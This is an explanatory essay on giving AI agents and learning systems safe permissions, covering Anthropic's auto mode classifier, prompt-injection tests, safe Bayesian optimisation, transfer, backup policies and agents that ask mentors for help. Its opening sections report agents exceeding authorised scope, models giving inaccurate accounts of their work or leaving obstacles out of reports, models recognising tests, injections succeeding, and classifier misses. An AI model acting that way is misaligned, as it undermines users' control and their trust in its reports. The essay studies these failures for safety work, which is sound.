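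The classifier does worse on the cases that matter most here, in which an agent goes beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic collected 52 real actions of this kind, and the classifier let 17 percent through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to clean up a set of proposed changes, for example, hasn't asked it to overwrite the project's history. Even with a list of permitted actions, somebody still has to decide which actions a request covers.

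Anthropic calls auto mode arguably a step backwards for users who check every action carefully, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. This is consistent with the experiment. A user's approval may be good evidence that an action is safe if they checked it carefully, but not if they have already approved many others that day.

Permissions also have to withstand attacks by outsiders. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping the agent will follow them. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 72 such scenarios ten times each. The attacks succeeded in 19 percent of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in 5.8 percent when Codex reviewed actions automatically. Three Claude models in auto mode resisted every attempt. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest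 models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average even with permission checks bypassed, so most of their resistance in this test came from the models themselves. The attackers had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and the test didn't include the safeguards in either company's own browser tools.

### An agent that doesn't keep to its permissions

Software can enforce some permissions, for instance by cutting off a network connection. Others exist only as instructions, which protect the user only if the agent follows them. For example, an agent told to fix one program may have a password that also opens another, and there may be no setting that prevents the agent from opening the second program.

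On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, partly because the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Rai also reports that in some tests the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

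The two faults make each other worse. A user who learns that an agent has exceeded its permissions can revoke them, but she often relies on the agent's own report to find out. If the report is wrong, she may grant the same permissions for the next task.

OpenAI was also trying to correct the opposite fault, giving up too early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks, but also more likely to continue without permission and to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. To an agent, a missing permission can look much like an ordinary technical obstacle, since both produce an error message. Training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles may therefore also teach it to bypass limits on what it is allowed to do.

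The problem appeared soon after the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on a test OpenAI built for it. The test was modelled on the Hugging Face incident and gives a model a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Since a good result for one version doesn't guarantee the same for the next, anyone who relies on an agent to respect its permissions has to test that again after every update.

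In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety document, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes a good score for staying within scope harder to trust.

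### Why people keep using defaults

Human-approved defaults are easier to set up than the other sources of a safe starting point, because a stop button or a list of forbidden commands requires no demonstrations or simulator. A small company can use them on the first day, before it has any record of how its agent behaves.

People can also read human-approved defaults. For example, a user of Claude Code can print the full list of auto mode's default rules and see that it blocks changes to the agent's own permissions. Nobody can read a neural network's policy this way, or tell by reading whether a function satisfies SafeOpt's bound on its norm. The advantage is smaller when a language model applies the rules, because a user can read a rule against sending out confidential data without knowing which data the model will treat as confidential.

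Someone who finds a fault in a default can often correct it the same day for all users. Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial examples of harmful behaviour and gave Anthropic those that got through. Anthropic then gave auto mode's classifier more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic had not seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version missed. It also missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version caught, so defaults need to be tested again even after a change that improves them overall.

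A permission set also covers actions that nobody anticipated, because it blocks anything not listed. For a coding agent, a needless refusal usually wastes a few minutes, and Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent of its employees' ordinary actions. But refusal is dangerous for an agent that has to keep acting. If a car's permissions don't cover an oncoming lorry in its lane, blocking every unlisted manoeuvre leaves the car heading for the lorry.

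## Carrying a certificate over to a similar situation

Blocking everything unlisted treats a slightly new situation like a completely new one. A drone's safe flight at 1 metre per second is good evidence that 1.05 metres per second is safe, but almost no evidence that 3 is. A certificate can carry over to a new situation that is close to a verified one, as long as "close" means that the danger is similar. Measuring closeness by speed is useful for a drone, whereas measuring it by floor colour would treat two flights over the same colour floor as identical even if one was three times as fast.

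### Pairing each setting with a situation

Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to what they call contexts, which are conditions that affect the result but that the algorithm doesn't choose, such as the weather or a robot's battery level. A seed is then a pair: a setting and a context in which that setting is safe. The algorithm compares two pairs by multiplying two kernels:

k((a, z), (a′, z′)) = k_a(a, a′) · k_z(z, z′)

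where a and a′ are settings and z and z′ are contexts. A result carries over strongly only if both the setting and the context are similar.

In the earlier example, the prior variance was 1, the noise variance was 0.01, the threshold was 0 and a single trial returned 1. With a band of two standard deviations, a new pair passes the safety test if its kernel value with the tried pair is at least about 0.9. The tried setting therefore passes in a new context whose similarity to the original is 0.95. In that new context, a setting whose similarity to the tried one is 0.95 barely passes, because the product is 0.9025, and a setting with a similarity of 0.9 fails, because the product is 0.855. The algorithm therefore has less freedom to try new settings in less familiar contexts.

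In a very unfamiliar context, there may be no setting that passes. Berkenkamp and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the algorithm only meets contexts with at least one known safe setting. They mention that someone can ensure this by supplying safe settings for every context in advance, or by having the algorithm stop and ask an expert whenever it has no safe setting. Under this assumption, the safety guarantee holds jointly for all contexts, in whatever order they arrive.

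The assumption is easy to satisfy when people control the context, but much harder for an agent working outdoors. A drone can wait for an expert before it takes off, but not when the wind picks up mid-flight.

### Flying faster in small steps

In the experiment that tested this method, a quadrotor followed a point moving round a circle 1 metre in radius. The algorithm tuned two controller parameters, which set how quickly the drone corrected its position and how strongly it damped its movements. The root-mean-square tracking error had to stay below 0.2 metres, and the drone could not rotate faster than 0.5 radians per second.

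Berkenkamp and colleagues first optimised the controller at 1 metre per second. They then treated speed as a context and repeatedly chose the highest speed for which the algorithm had identified a safe setting. They reached 1.8 metres per second, and any higher speed would have broken the limit on the tracking error.

The algorithm could not have certified 1.8 metres per second from the first flights alone. The kernel's length scale for speed, which sets how quickly similarity fades, was 0.25. At that setting, two flights have a similarity of about 0.95 if their speeds differ by 0.05 metres per second, about 0.85 if they differ by 0.1, and only 0.03 if one is at 1 metre per second and the other at 1.8. The drone therefore had to gather new evidence at intermediate speeds.

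This caution was justified, because the best settings at low speed became unsafe at high speed. At 1 metre per second, the best controller corrected errors aggressively. At higher speeds, the drone lagged behind the moving point and needed a gentler controller to stay within the limits.

The researchers also had to choose the length scale before the experiment and keep it fixed. Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that estimating it during the run can produce bands that miss the true function, because the algorithm chooses its own data. The user therefore has to supply a measure of similarity as well as a seed. If the length scale for speed is too long, the algorithm will rely too heavily on data from old flights when it tries new speeds.

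### Using data from a related machine

Small steps don't help a learner reach another safe region if an unsafe gap separates it from the seed. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that rely on a Gaussian process without a Lipschitz constant. If the kernel fades with distance, no setting beyond a certain radius of the existing data can pass the safety test. In the paper's example, with ten measurements and a length scale of about 0.126, that radius is 0.563. A second safe region lies more than 0.7 away, so the algorithm never tries it.

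Li and colleagues get across such gaps with data from a related task, such as tuning an earlier machine of the same type. One version of their method models the new machine's safety function as the old machine's function plus a difference:

f_new(x) = f_old(x) + g(x)

Suppose the old machine's value at some distant setting is 1, with negligible uncertainty, and the safety threshold is 0. If the difference g between the machines is modelled with a standard deviation of 0.3, the band for the new machine runs from 0.4 to 1.6, so the setting passes even though nobody has tried anything near it on that machine. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the band runs from −0.2 to 2.2 and the setting fails. The size of g therefore acts as a distance between the two machines.

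Li and colleagues counted how many separate safe regions each method reached on three kinds of artificial problem:

| Method | Random functions of one parameter | Random functions of two parameters | Branin test function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, modelling the difference as above | 1.79 | 2.77 | 2 |
| Transfer, with a more flexible link between tasks | 1.78 | 2.68 | 2 |
| Meta-learned prior | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1 |
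| No data from another task | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1 |

The figures are averages over repeated runs. The meta-learned prior comes from a method that Rothfuss and colleagues published in 2022. The method learns the parameters of the Gaussian process from earlier tasks, so the user doesn't have to guess them, and then keeps them fixed. In this comparison, it rarely reached a second region.

The comparison doesn't settle how well meta-learning can work. Meta-learning usually needs several earlier tasks to separate what the tasks share from what is peculiar to each, but only one was available, which Li and colleagues suggest as a reason for the poor result. They also replaced the method's rule for choosing trials, because they wanted to learn a whole function and not just find its maximum.

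The test problems also suited transfer. Li and colleagues kept only those where the new task had at least two separate safe regions, each with a safe counterpart in the old task. The counts therefore show what transfer can achieve when the old task is a good guide to the new one.

The transfer methods generally mistook unsafe settings for safe ones about as rarely as the method without extra data. The main exception was in a test on recordings of two real engines, with 13 inputs. There, the more flexible transfer model was overconfident about safety at first, probably because it had too many parameters for the data, but it improved after a refit at 100 queries. These mistakes did no harm, because the algorithm was choosing from existing recordings rather than running an engine.

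Transfer still requires a seed. In these experiments, the algorithm started with 10 or 20 safe measurements from the new task, as well as 100 to 500 from the old one. It used the new task's measurements, which at first came only from around the seed, to estimate how much the two tasks differed. Suppose two engines behave identically at low load, but one has a worn bearing that overheats at high load. If all the initial data come from low load, the algorithm may estimate that the engines are nearly the same and certify as safe a high load that destroys the bearing.

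Data from the old task don't have to be safe. Li and colleagues note that the data can come from a simulator without any constraints, in which case g represents the sim-to-real gap.

### Crossing a gap with a backup ready

GoSafe, which Baumann and colleagues introduced in 2021, can reach separate safe regions without data from another machine. Sukhija and colleagues extended it in 2023 with GoSafeOpt, which can handle systems with more dimensions. Both methods sometimes try a setting outside the certified region, with a known safe policy ready to take over.

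The algorithm monitors the machine's state during such a trial. If the state gets too close to the edge of the region from which the backup policy can recover, the backup takes control. If the trial finishes without an intervention, the algorithm adds the new setting to its safe set and can explore around it. Safety during the trial depends on the distance between the machine's current state and the states from which the backup is known to work, and no longer on the distance between the new setting and the old ones.

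The user therefore has to provide a safe starting policy, a way to measure the state, and some reason to believe the backup will work from the states the machine reaches. As Li and colleagues point out, GoSafe also assumes that the machine approaches danger slowly enough to be stopped in time.

Suppose a new controller setting heats a furnace by 1 degree per second, and the furnace is 20 degrees below its limit. If the backup needs five seconds to stop the rise, it can wait until the furnace is just over 5 degrees below the limit. If another setting heats the furnace by 10 degrees per second, the same backup has to act at least 50 degrees below the limit, so it is already too late when the trial begins. Some actions of a software agent, such as sending an email with confidential data, happen in one step, so there is no intermediate state in which a backup could intervene.

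### Reusing a safety policy where the physics is the same

A hiker can walk safely through unfamiliar country because the skills that prevent a fall work in many places. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) applies this idea to robots. A policy that learned to prevent falls in one place may also prevent them in another, because the laws that govern a robot's motion are often the same from place to place.

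The method first trains a safety policy in simulation, from many starting states, to return the robot to a stable condition. It then trains a second policy to reach goals. While the second policy explores, the program estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to stabilise the robot, averaged over the worst 10 percent of predicted outcomes. If the estimate is too high, or the predicted distance from failure is too small, the safety policy takes over.

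The tests used two simulated systems, a cart that balances a pole and a flying drone. Neither has an emergency stop, and doing nothing leads to failure in both. On the cart, the worst of 12 runs had 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so this was about 27 failures in 1,000 episodes. The worst of nine drone runs had seven mistakes in a million steps, and some runs on each system had none.

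More caution made the cart safer but less useful. In the main version, the safety policy took over when the predicted recovery time exceeded 70 steps and gave control back when it fell below 30. The cart reached about 70 percent of its goals, compared with 98 percent for an ordinary learner that ignored safety. When the safety policy took over at 30 steps instead, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached far fewer goals.

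The quality of the safety policy made a large difference. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies for the cart and used each in three runs. One had no mistakes in any of its runs, while the worst had more than 25. In every failure on the cart, the safety policy was already in control but had taken over too late. In a typical case, the neural networks' estimates of the danger differed sharply before the failure, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states.

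These failures happened even though the physics was the same in both phases. The robot reached combinations of speed and tilt that the safety policy hadn't practised enough. It could do so anywhere, so a distance based on location would have missed the danger. Conversely, practising every combination of speed and tilt in still air doesn't certify a drone for the same combinations in a gusty alley, where the air behaves differently.

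### Constants that the user can't know

The methods based on Gaussian processes need a band that contains the true function, and SafeOpt's formula for the band's width requires a bound on the function's norm. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, every known implementation had instead used a rule of thumb, such as a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. For example, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a multiple of 2 for the first drone flights, which were safe even though SafeOpt's theorem didn't guarantee it.

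To see how much this matters, the researchers behind the critique generated a function with a known norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times in each of three versions:

| Width of the band | Norm given to the algorithm | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2 standard deviations | None | 2,862 |
| A modern formula | 10 (correct) | 0 |
| The same formula | 2.5 (too low) | 1,338 |

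The last two versions permitted a failure probability of 1 percent, or about 100 unsafe runs. The correct norm kept the algorithm safe, but a norm that was too low led to more than 13 times as many unsafe runs as permitted. In a real problem, the user wouldn't know whether their norm was correct or too low.

Engineers have no practical way to work out this norm for an unknown function. Guessing very high doesn't solve the problem, because they can't tell how high is high enough, and a very high guess can make the bands so wide that the algorithm never leaves the seed. They also can't tune the guess by trial and error, because every trial has to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety relies on this bound.

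The critique's remedy is an algorithm called LoSBO, which takes the Gaussian process out of the safety test. After a trial at x that returns y, a new setting x′ joins the safe set if

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error, and L and h are the Lipschitz constant and the safety threshold, as before. If y = 1, E = 0.2, L = 2 and h = 0, the trial certifies every setting within a distance of 0.4.

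If L, E and the seed are right, every trial is certain to be safe, not just very likely to be. The Gaussian process is only used to choose which certified setting to try next, so a bad model can waste trials without causing a violation. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that it will find the best reachable setting, although it explored well in the paper's experiments.

They prefer L and E because an engineer can interpret them as a rate of change and a sensor error. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that both are still unknown and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. It therefore makes a deliberately high estimate of the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. *PACSBO* (2024) had already proposed an algorithm that doesn't need the norm in advance.

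Estimating a number means the user doesn't have to know it in advance, but it requires some assumption that connects the settings already tried with untried ones. The critique makes the related point that the data for estimating L must come from trials that are already safe.

Adding contexts makes the problem harder, because the constants then have to hold across situations as well as settings. To certify a drone in a stronger wind, the user needs to know a limit on how fast the danger can grow with wind speed, including in winds too strong to test.

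### Two requests that look alike

A general agent's situation may consist of a written request, a few screenshots and the output of several tools. Unlike wind speed, the difference between two such situations has no obvious unit. One could count the characters that differ between two texts, or compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. But two situations that are close by either measure may not be equally dangerous.

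Suppose an agent receives the instruction "Empty the orders table before tonight's test" and a configuration file, 2,000 characters in total. The file specifies the database orders-test-1, which holds invented data, and the agent safely empties the table. A month later, it gets the same instruction and file, except that the database is now orders-test-7. During a recent outage, an engineer switched the company's website to that database, so it now holds real customers' orders.

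The two situations differ by one character in 2,000, a distance of 0.0005. Suppose the safety margin of deleting the data is 1 in the first situation and −1 in the second. The margin changes by 2 over this distance, so the Lipschitz constant must be at least 2/0.0005 = 4,000. With that constant, the certificate from the first situation extends a distance of 1/4,000 = 0.00025, or half a character, so it covers only the exact text the agent has already seen. A constant of 1,000 would cover changes of up to two characters, but it would also certify deleting the real orders in the second situation.

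Translating the first request into Finnish would change almost every character without making the deletion any more dangerous. An embedding might correctly place the translation near the original, but it would probably also place the two databases close together, because their names are used in the same way.

A better measure would use facts about the database that affect the danger, such as whether a backup exists and how many orders arrived in the past hour. The agent could look these up without changing anything. If the test database received no orders and the other received 4,000, the two situations would be far apart. But someone has to know in advance that these facts matter, and the agent needs a tool that can report them. The same difficulty arises when people choose features for inferring safety rules from demonstrations.

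Another possibility is to train several models to estimate the danger and treat their disagreement as a sign of novelty. The cart's failures suggest this can reveal gaps in training. But if every database with "test" in its name was harmless in the training data, all the models may agree that this one is harmless too.

Recognising a difference also helps only if it changes what the agent does. In Anthropic's re-runs of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, evidence that the target was a real company barely changed the model's behaviour.

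A novelty detector with a low error rate on randomly chosen plans gives little protection when an agent searches for high-scoring ones. Suppose the detector wrongly accepts one dangerous plan in 1,000. If the agent considers 10,000 dangerous plans that score higher than any safe one, the detector will accept about ten, and the agent will choose one of them.

Even without this pressure, the user has to decide how many false alarms to accept. Suppose one step in 10,000 is dangerous, and the detector catches 95 percent of dangerous steps but flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Over a million steps, it catches 95 dangerous steps, misses five and raises 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine, but the agent needs something safe to do after every alarm.

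## Acting where nothing has been verified: asking for help

After an alarm, the agent could ask a mentor what to do. It would then need no stock of safe actions before it starts, because the mentor would supply a safe action whenever the agent lacked one. Similarly, a learner driver doesn't need to have practised at every junction in town, as long as her instructor can tell her what to do at the next one.

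An agent that asks at every step is as safe as its mentor, but then the mentor is doing the agent's job. The theory therefore concerns how rarely an agent can ask and still be about as safe as the mentor.

### Why small risks add up

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that acts for T rounds. In round t it sees a situation x_t and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) of an action y_t is the probability that the round passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through every round is the product of the payoffs:

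μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

With a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per round, the agent has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, because 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37. For a 99 percent chance of surviving, the risk per round would have to be about 0.001 percent.

Most work on online learning, in which an agent has to perform well while it learns, sets the easier goal of making the average loss per round approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Suppose the average risk per round is 1/√T. Over 10,000 rounds it is 1 percent, and the agent has practically no chance of surviving them all. Over a million rounds the average risk is only 0.1 percent, but the chance of survival is even smaller.

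Plaut and colleagues therefore compare the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds with the agent's. They want both the difference and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. The agent never observes the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

### Advice that carries over

An agent that asks less and less often has to reuse old answers. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, which means that advice for one situation is almost as good in a similar one. If π^m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′,

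|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side is the difference in safety, when the agent is in x, between following the mentor's advice for x and following their advice for x′. Suppose a doctor has chosen a dose for a patient who weighs 70 kilograms, and the agent gives the same dose to a patient who weighs 72. If L is 0.0001 per kilogram, the extra risk is at most 0.0002.

SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant limits how fast safety can change, whereas local generalization allows the danger to differ greatly between two situations if the same advice suits both. A mountain road beside a cliff is more dangerous than the same road beside a field, but if the mentor would stay in the lane on both, advice given for one works equally well on the other.

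Whether the assumption holds depends on how one measures distance. In their 2025 paper on irreversible errors, Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 millimetres wide and the other 3.1, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone would violate the assumption, and a better measure would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or how the measure works, but it needs to know how far its present situation is from the nearest relevant one it has asked about.

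### When the agent has to keep asking

Local generalization isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approaches zero, there are problems in which the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. In these problems each error adds only a tiny risk, unlike in the Heaven or Hell problem, where a single wrong guess is fatal.

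In the proof, situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin toss decides which. The other action is most dangerous in the middle of the section and becomes perfectly safe at its edges, so the risk never changes faster than L allows. Because the coin tosses are independent, an answer in one section gives no information about any other section.

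Suppose L = 1, the line is divided into 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. A wrong action then carries a risk of at most one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 of the sections, and it guesses wrongly in about half of those. Each section comes up about 100 times, so the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000.

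The proof needs more sections than questions but fewer sections than rounds. With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each and never need to guess. With a million, a wrong action would carry a risk of at most one in two million, and even an agent that was wrong every time would have a 61 percent chance of survival. A suitable number of sections always exists for large enough T if questions make up a vanishing share of the rounds.

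The agent would fail even if it knew L and the entire sequence of situations in advance, because the mentor's policy has no pattern to learn. The result is less discouraging than it sounds, since a real mentor usually follows rules that cover many situations, but somebody still has to justify the claim that the mentor's behaviour is regular enough.

### How the algorithm decides when to ask

To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if errors were harmless. One measure of how hard a class is to learn is its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers.

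One example is a class of policies that each give a drug to every patient whose temperature is above some cutoff. For any one patient, some policies give the drug and others don't. For two patients, no policy treats only the cooler one, so the VC dimension is 1. In the negative result, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are spread out, meaning that no small region is far more likely than its size alone would make it. If an adversary can choose each situation freely, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. Even the temperature rule doesn't meet this condition, because the adversary can always choose a temperature for which the earlier answers don't settle what the mentor would do.

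In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a policy at random from the candidates, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor, and finds the action this policy proposes.
2. It looks for a sufficiently similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the same action.
3. If there is one, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
4. In a small share of rounds chosen at random, it asks anyway and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

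The second step requires an example of the instructor taking the proposed action in a similar situation. If the agent proposes to accelerate at a junction but only has examples of the instructor braking at similar ones, it has to ask for help.

The random questions make wrong actions rare, and the distance check limits how much risk each one adds. If the agent makes 200 errors and each adds a risk of at most 0.00005, the total added risk is at most 1 percent. As T grows, the algorithm uses a shorter distance, so the total added risk approaches zero even though the agent has more chances to err.

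### Without resets, and in many dimensions

The 2024 model scores the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so an agent that drives into a swamp isn't penalized for ending up there. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also do well when its own actions determine what happens next and nobody resets it after an error.

Plaut and colleagues answer this question in a later paper. They compare the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting state, so ending up in the swamp counts against the agent for the rest of the run. They also require advice from a similar state to lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. The agent's errors then have a small total chance δ of taking it somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone. Even if it earns nothing after that, its average loss per step is at most about δ, which approaches zero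 as T grows.

The bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions, or separate quantities, that describe a state. Ignoring constants, it gives these figures:

| Dimensions n | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed for the share to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
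| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The agent needs an answer near every state it may visit. Ten evenly spaced answers cover a line as densely as 10 billion cover a ten-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n, the number of dimensions, is large. In ten dimensions, an agent that takes one step a second would take over 300 trillion years to reach the 10 percent share.

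The bound describes the worst case, and an agent that works in only a small part of the space might ask for help much less often. Plaut and colleagues also expect that giving the agent recorded examples at the start could improve the bound considerably. Demonstrations would then reduce the number of requests for help without having to cover every situation.

They write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Some of its calculations are expensive, and it needs a perfect novelty detector.

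### Learning from an advisor who is only sometimes right

Other designs make different assumptions about the mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) lets the agent hand over a step to an advisor, who acts in its place. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, must take the best action with at least a small probability ε. If ε = 0.05, an advisor who takes the best action one time in ten in each state and otherwise makes harmless mistakes is good enough.

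The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world might work and how the advisor might behave. It draws one at random according to their probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each step, it checks whether the advisor has some chance of taking the action it plans to take under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates to the advisor if not.

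Suppose the agent wants to open a valve, but one of its hypotheses implies that the engineer who advises it would never do so in the current state. The agent lets the engineer act instead. If the engineer opens the valve, that hypothesis is false and the agent discards it. Once none of the remaining hypotheses implies that the engineer would never open the valve in that state, the agent may open it there itself.

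A single observation can certify an action in this way only because the advisor never makes a dangerous mistake. If the engineer once opens the wrong valve and by luck nothing happens, the agent may treat opening it as safe from then on. This requirement allows an advisor who is usually mediocre, but not one who is occasionally dangerous.

Kosoy's agent can eventually do almost as well as the best policy, even if the advisor never does. The number of delegations also grows slowly with the planning horizon. A horizon 10,000 times longer multiplies the bound on delegations by only ten, but 100 times as many hypotheses multiply it by more than 1,000. The proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

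### An agent that avoids being the first

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace the finite list with a prior over a very large class of world-models. The agent keeps the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts, and follows the plan whose worst result is best. If every plan could be worthless, it lets the mentor act. It may also defer to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the agent's own cautious plan would.

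This makes the agent reluctant to cause anything for the first time. For any event that has never happened, the class contains a model that agrees with the true one until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent's experience can't count against this model, because it has made the same predictions as the true one so far. As long as the agent keeps this model among those it considers, every plan that causes the event has a worst result of zero.

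Cohen and colleagues later argued that a similar hypothesis makes ordinary imitators unsafe, because such imitators average over their hypotheses. The pessimistic agent instead has to choose actions that are acceptable under its most pessimistic hypothesis.

Let w be the prior weight of the true model and c the weight of its gloomy counterpart relative to it. The probability that the agent ever causes the event before the mentor has is at most

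(1 − β) / (c · w)

If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping this probability below 1 percent requires β to be above 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act alone at first can raise the weight of the true model, so that a less extreme β is enough. But nobody could calculate w or c for a real environment, and the ideal agent requires too much computation except with very simple models.

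Unlike a list of forbidden actions, this approach doesn't require the designers to describe the catastrophe or even be able to recognise it. But the theorem covers only events that haven't happened yet. If the mentor causes a certain kind of accident once, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing another. The approach also doesn't distinguish good new events from bad ones, so it discourages the agent from being the first to try a cure as much as from being the first to cause an explosion.

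A pessimistic agent can do better than the mentor it learns from. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. In general, the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help approaches zero.

The designs compare as follows:

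| Design | What the mentor must be like | What else the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Follows a fixed policy from a known, learnable class; the agent ends up about as safe as this policy | An accurate measure of how similar two situations are |
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes the best action | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth |
| Cohen and Hutter | Doesn't cause the catastrophe in question | A prior that includes the true world and the mentor's policy |

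### Whether the mentor knows what to do

None of these designs makes the agent safe if the mentor isn't. Under Plaut and colleagues' standard, an agent succeeds if it is nearly as safe as its mentor. A mentor with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has about a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one, and an agent with the same odds would meet the standard. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

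A mentor's record may not predict how reliably the mentor will answer the agent's questions. Suppose a doctor makes a serious error in 1 in 1,000 ordinary cases and 1 in 10 rare cases, and that 1 percent of cases are rare. Her overall error rate is about 0.2 percent, which looks excellent. But an agent that handles the ordinary cases itself and refers only the rare ones to her will get a seriously wrong answer to 1 in 10 of its questions. The agent asks because a situation is unfamiliar, and it may be unfamiliar to the mentor for the same reason.

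The agent can also spread a mistaken answer. If the doctor recommends the wrong drug for an unusual reaction, the agent may give it to every similar patient without asking again. An independent second opinion on the first such case would therefore be worth much more than one on an ordinary case.

Mentors are also less consistent than Plaut and colleagues' model requires. In the model, the mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation, but a person may become careless after fifty questions. The mentor in the model also sees the whole situation, whereas a remote mentor often sees only what the agent's cameras or reports show. If these leave out a problem, even a good mentor may give advice that doesn't fit the agent's actual situation.

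### When 800 cars ask for help

In the mathematical models, a mentor answers each request for help before anything else happens, so requests never queue, but a queue did form in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes what happened to the company's driverless taxis when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of a city and traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

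The remote staff act as mentors. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that they advise the car but don't take control of it. The Voice of San Francisco, covering a city hearing in March 2026, reported that there were about 70 of them, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., and Waymo recorded 1,593 stops there, so some cars stopped more than once.

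Such a system can fail suddenly when cars need help more often. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help after an hour of driving, and each answer takes an assistant one minute. About 13 assistants are then busy at any moment, so 70 are more than enough. If each car asks after six minutes of driving instead, 70 assistants can't keep up. They can answer 70 requests a minute, which keeps only about 420 cars moving. The other 380 or so are stopped, and each request takes more than five minutes instead of one. These rates are invented, and Waymo may have had fewer than 70 assistants on duty that evening.

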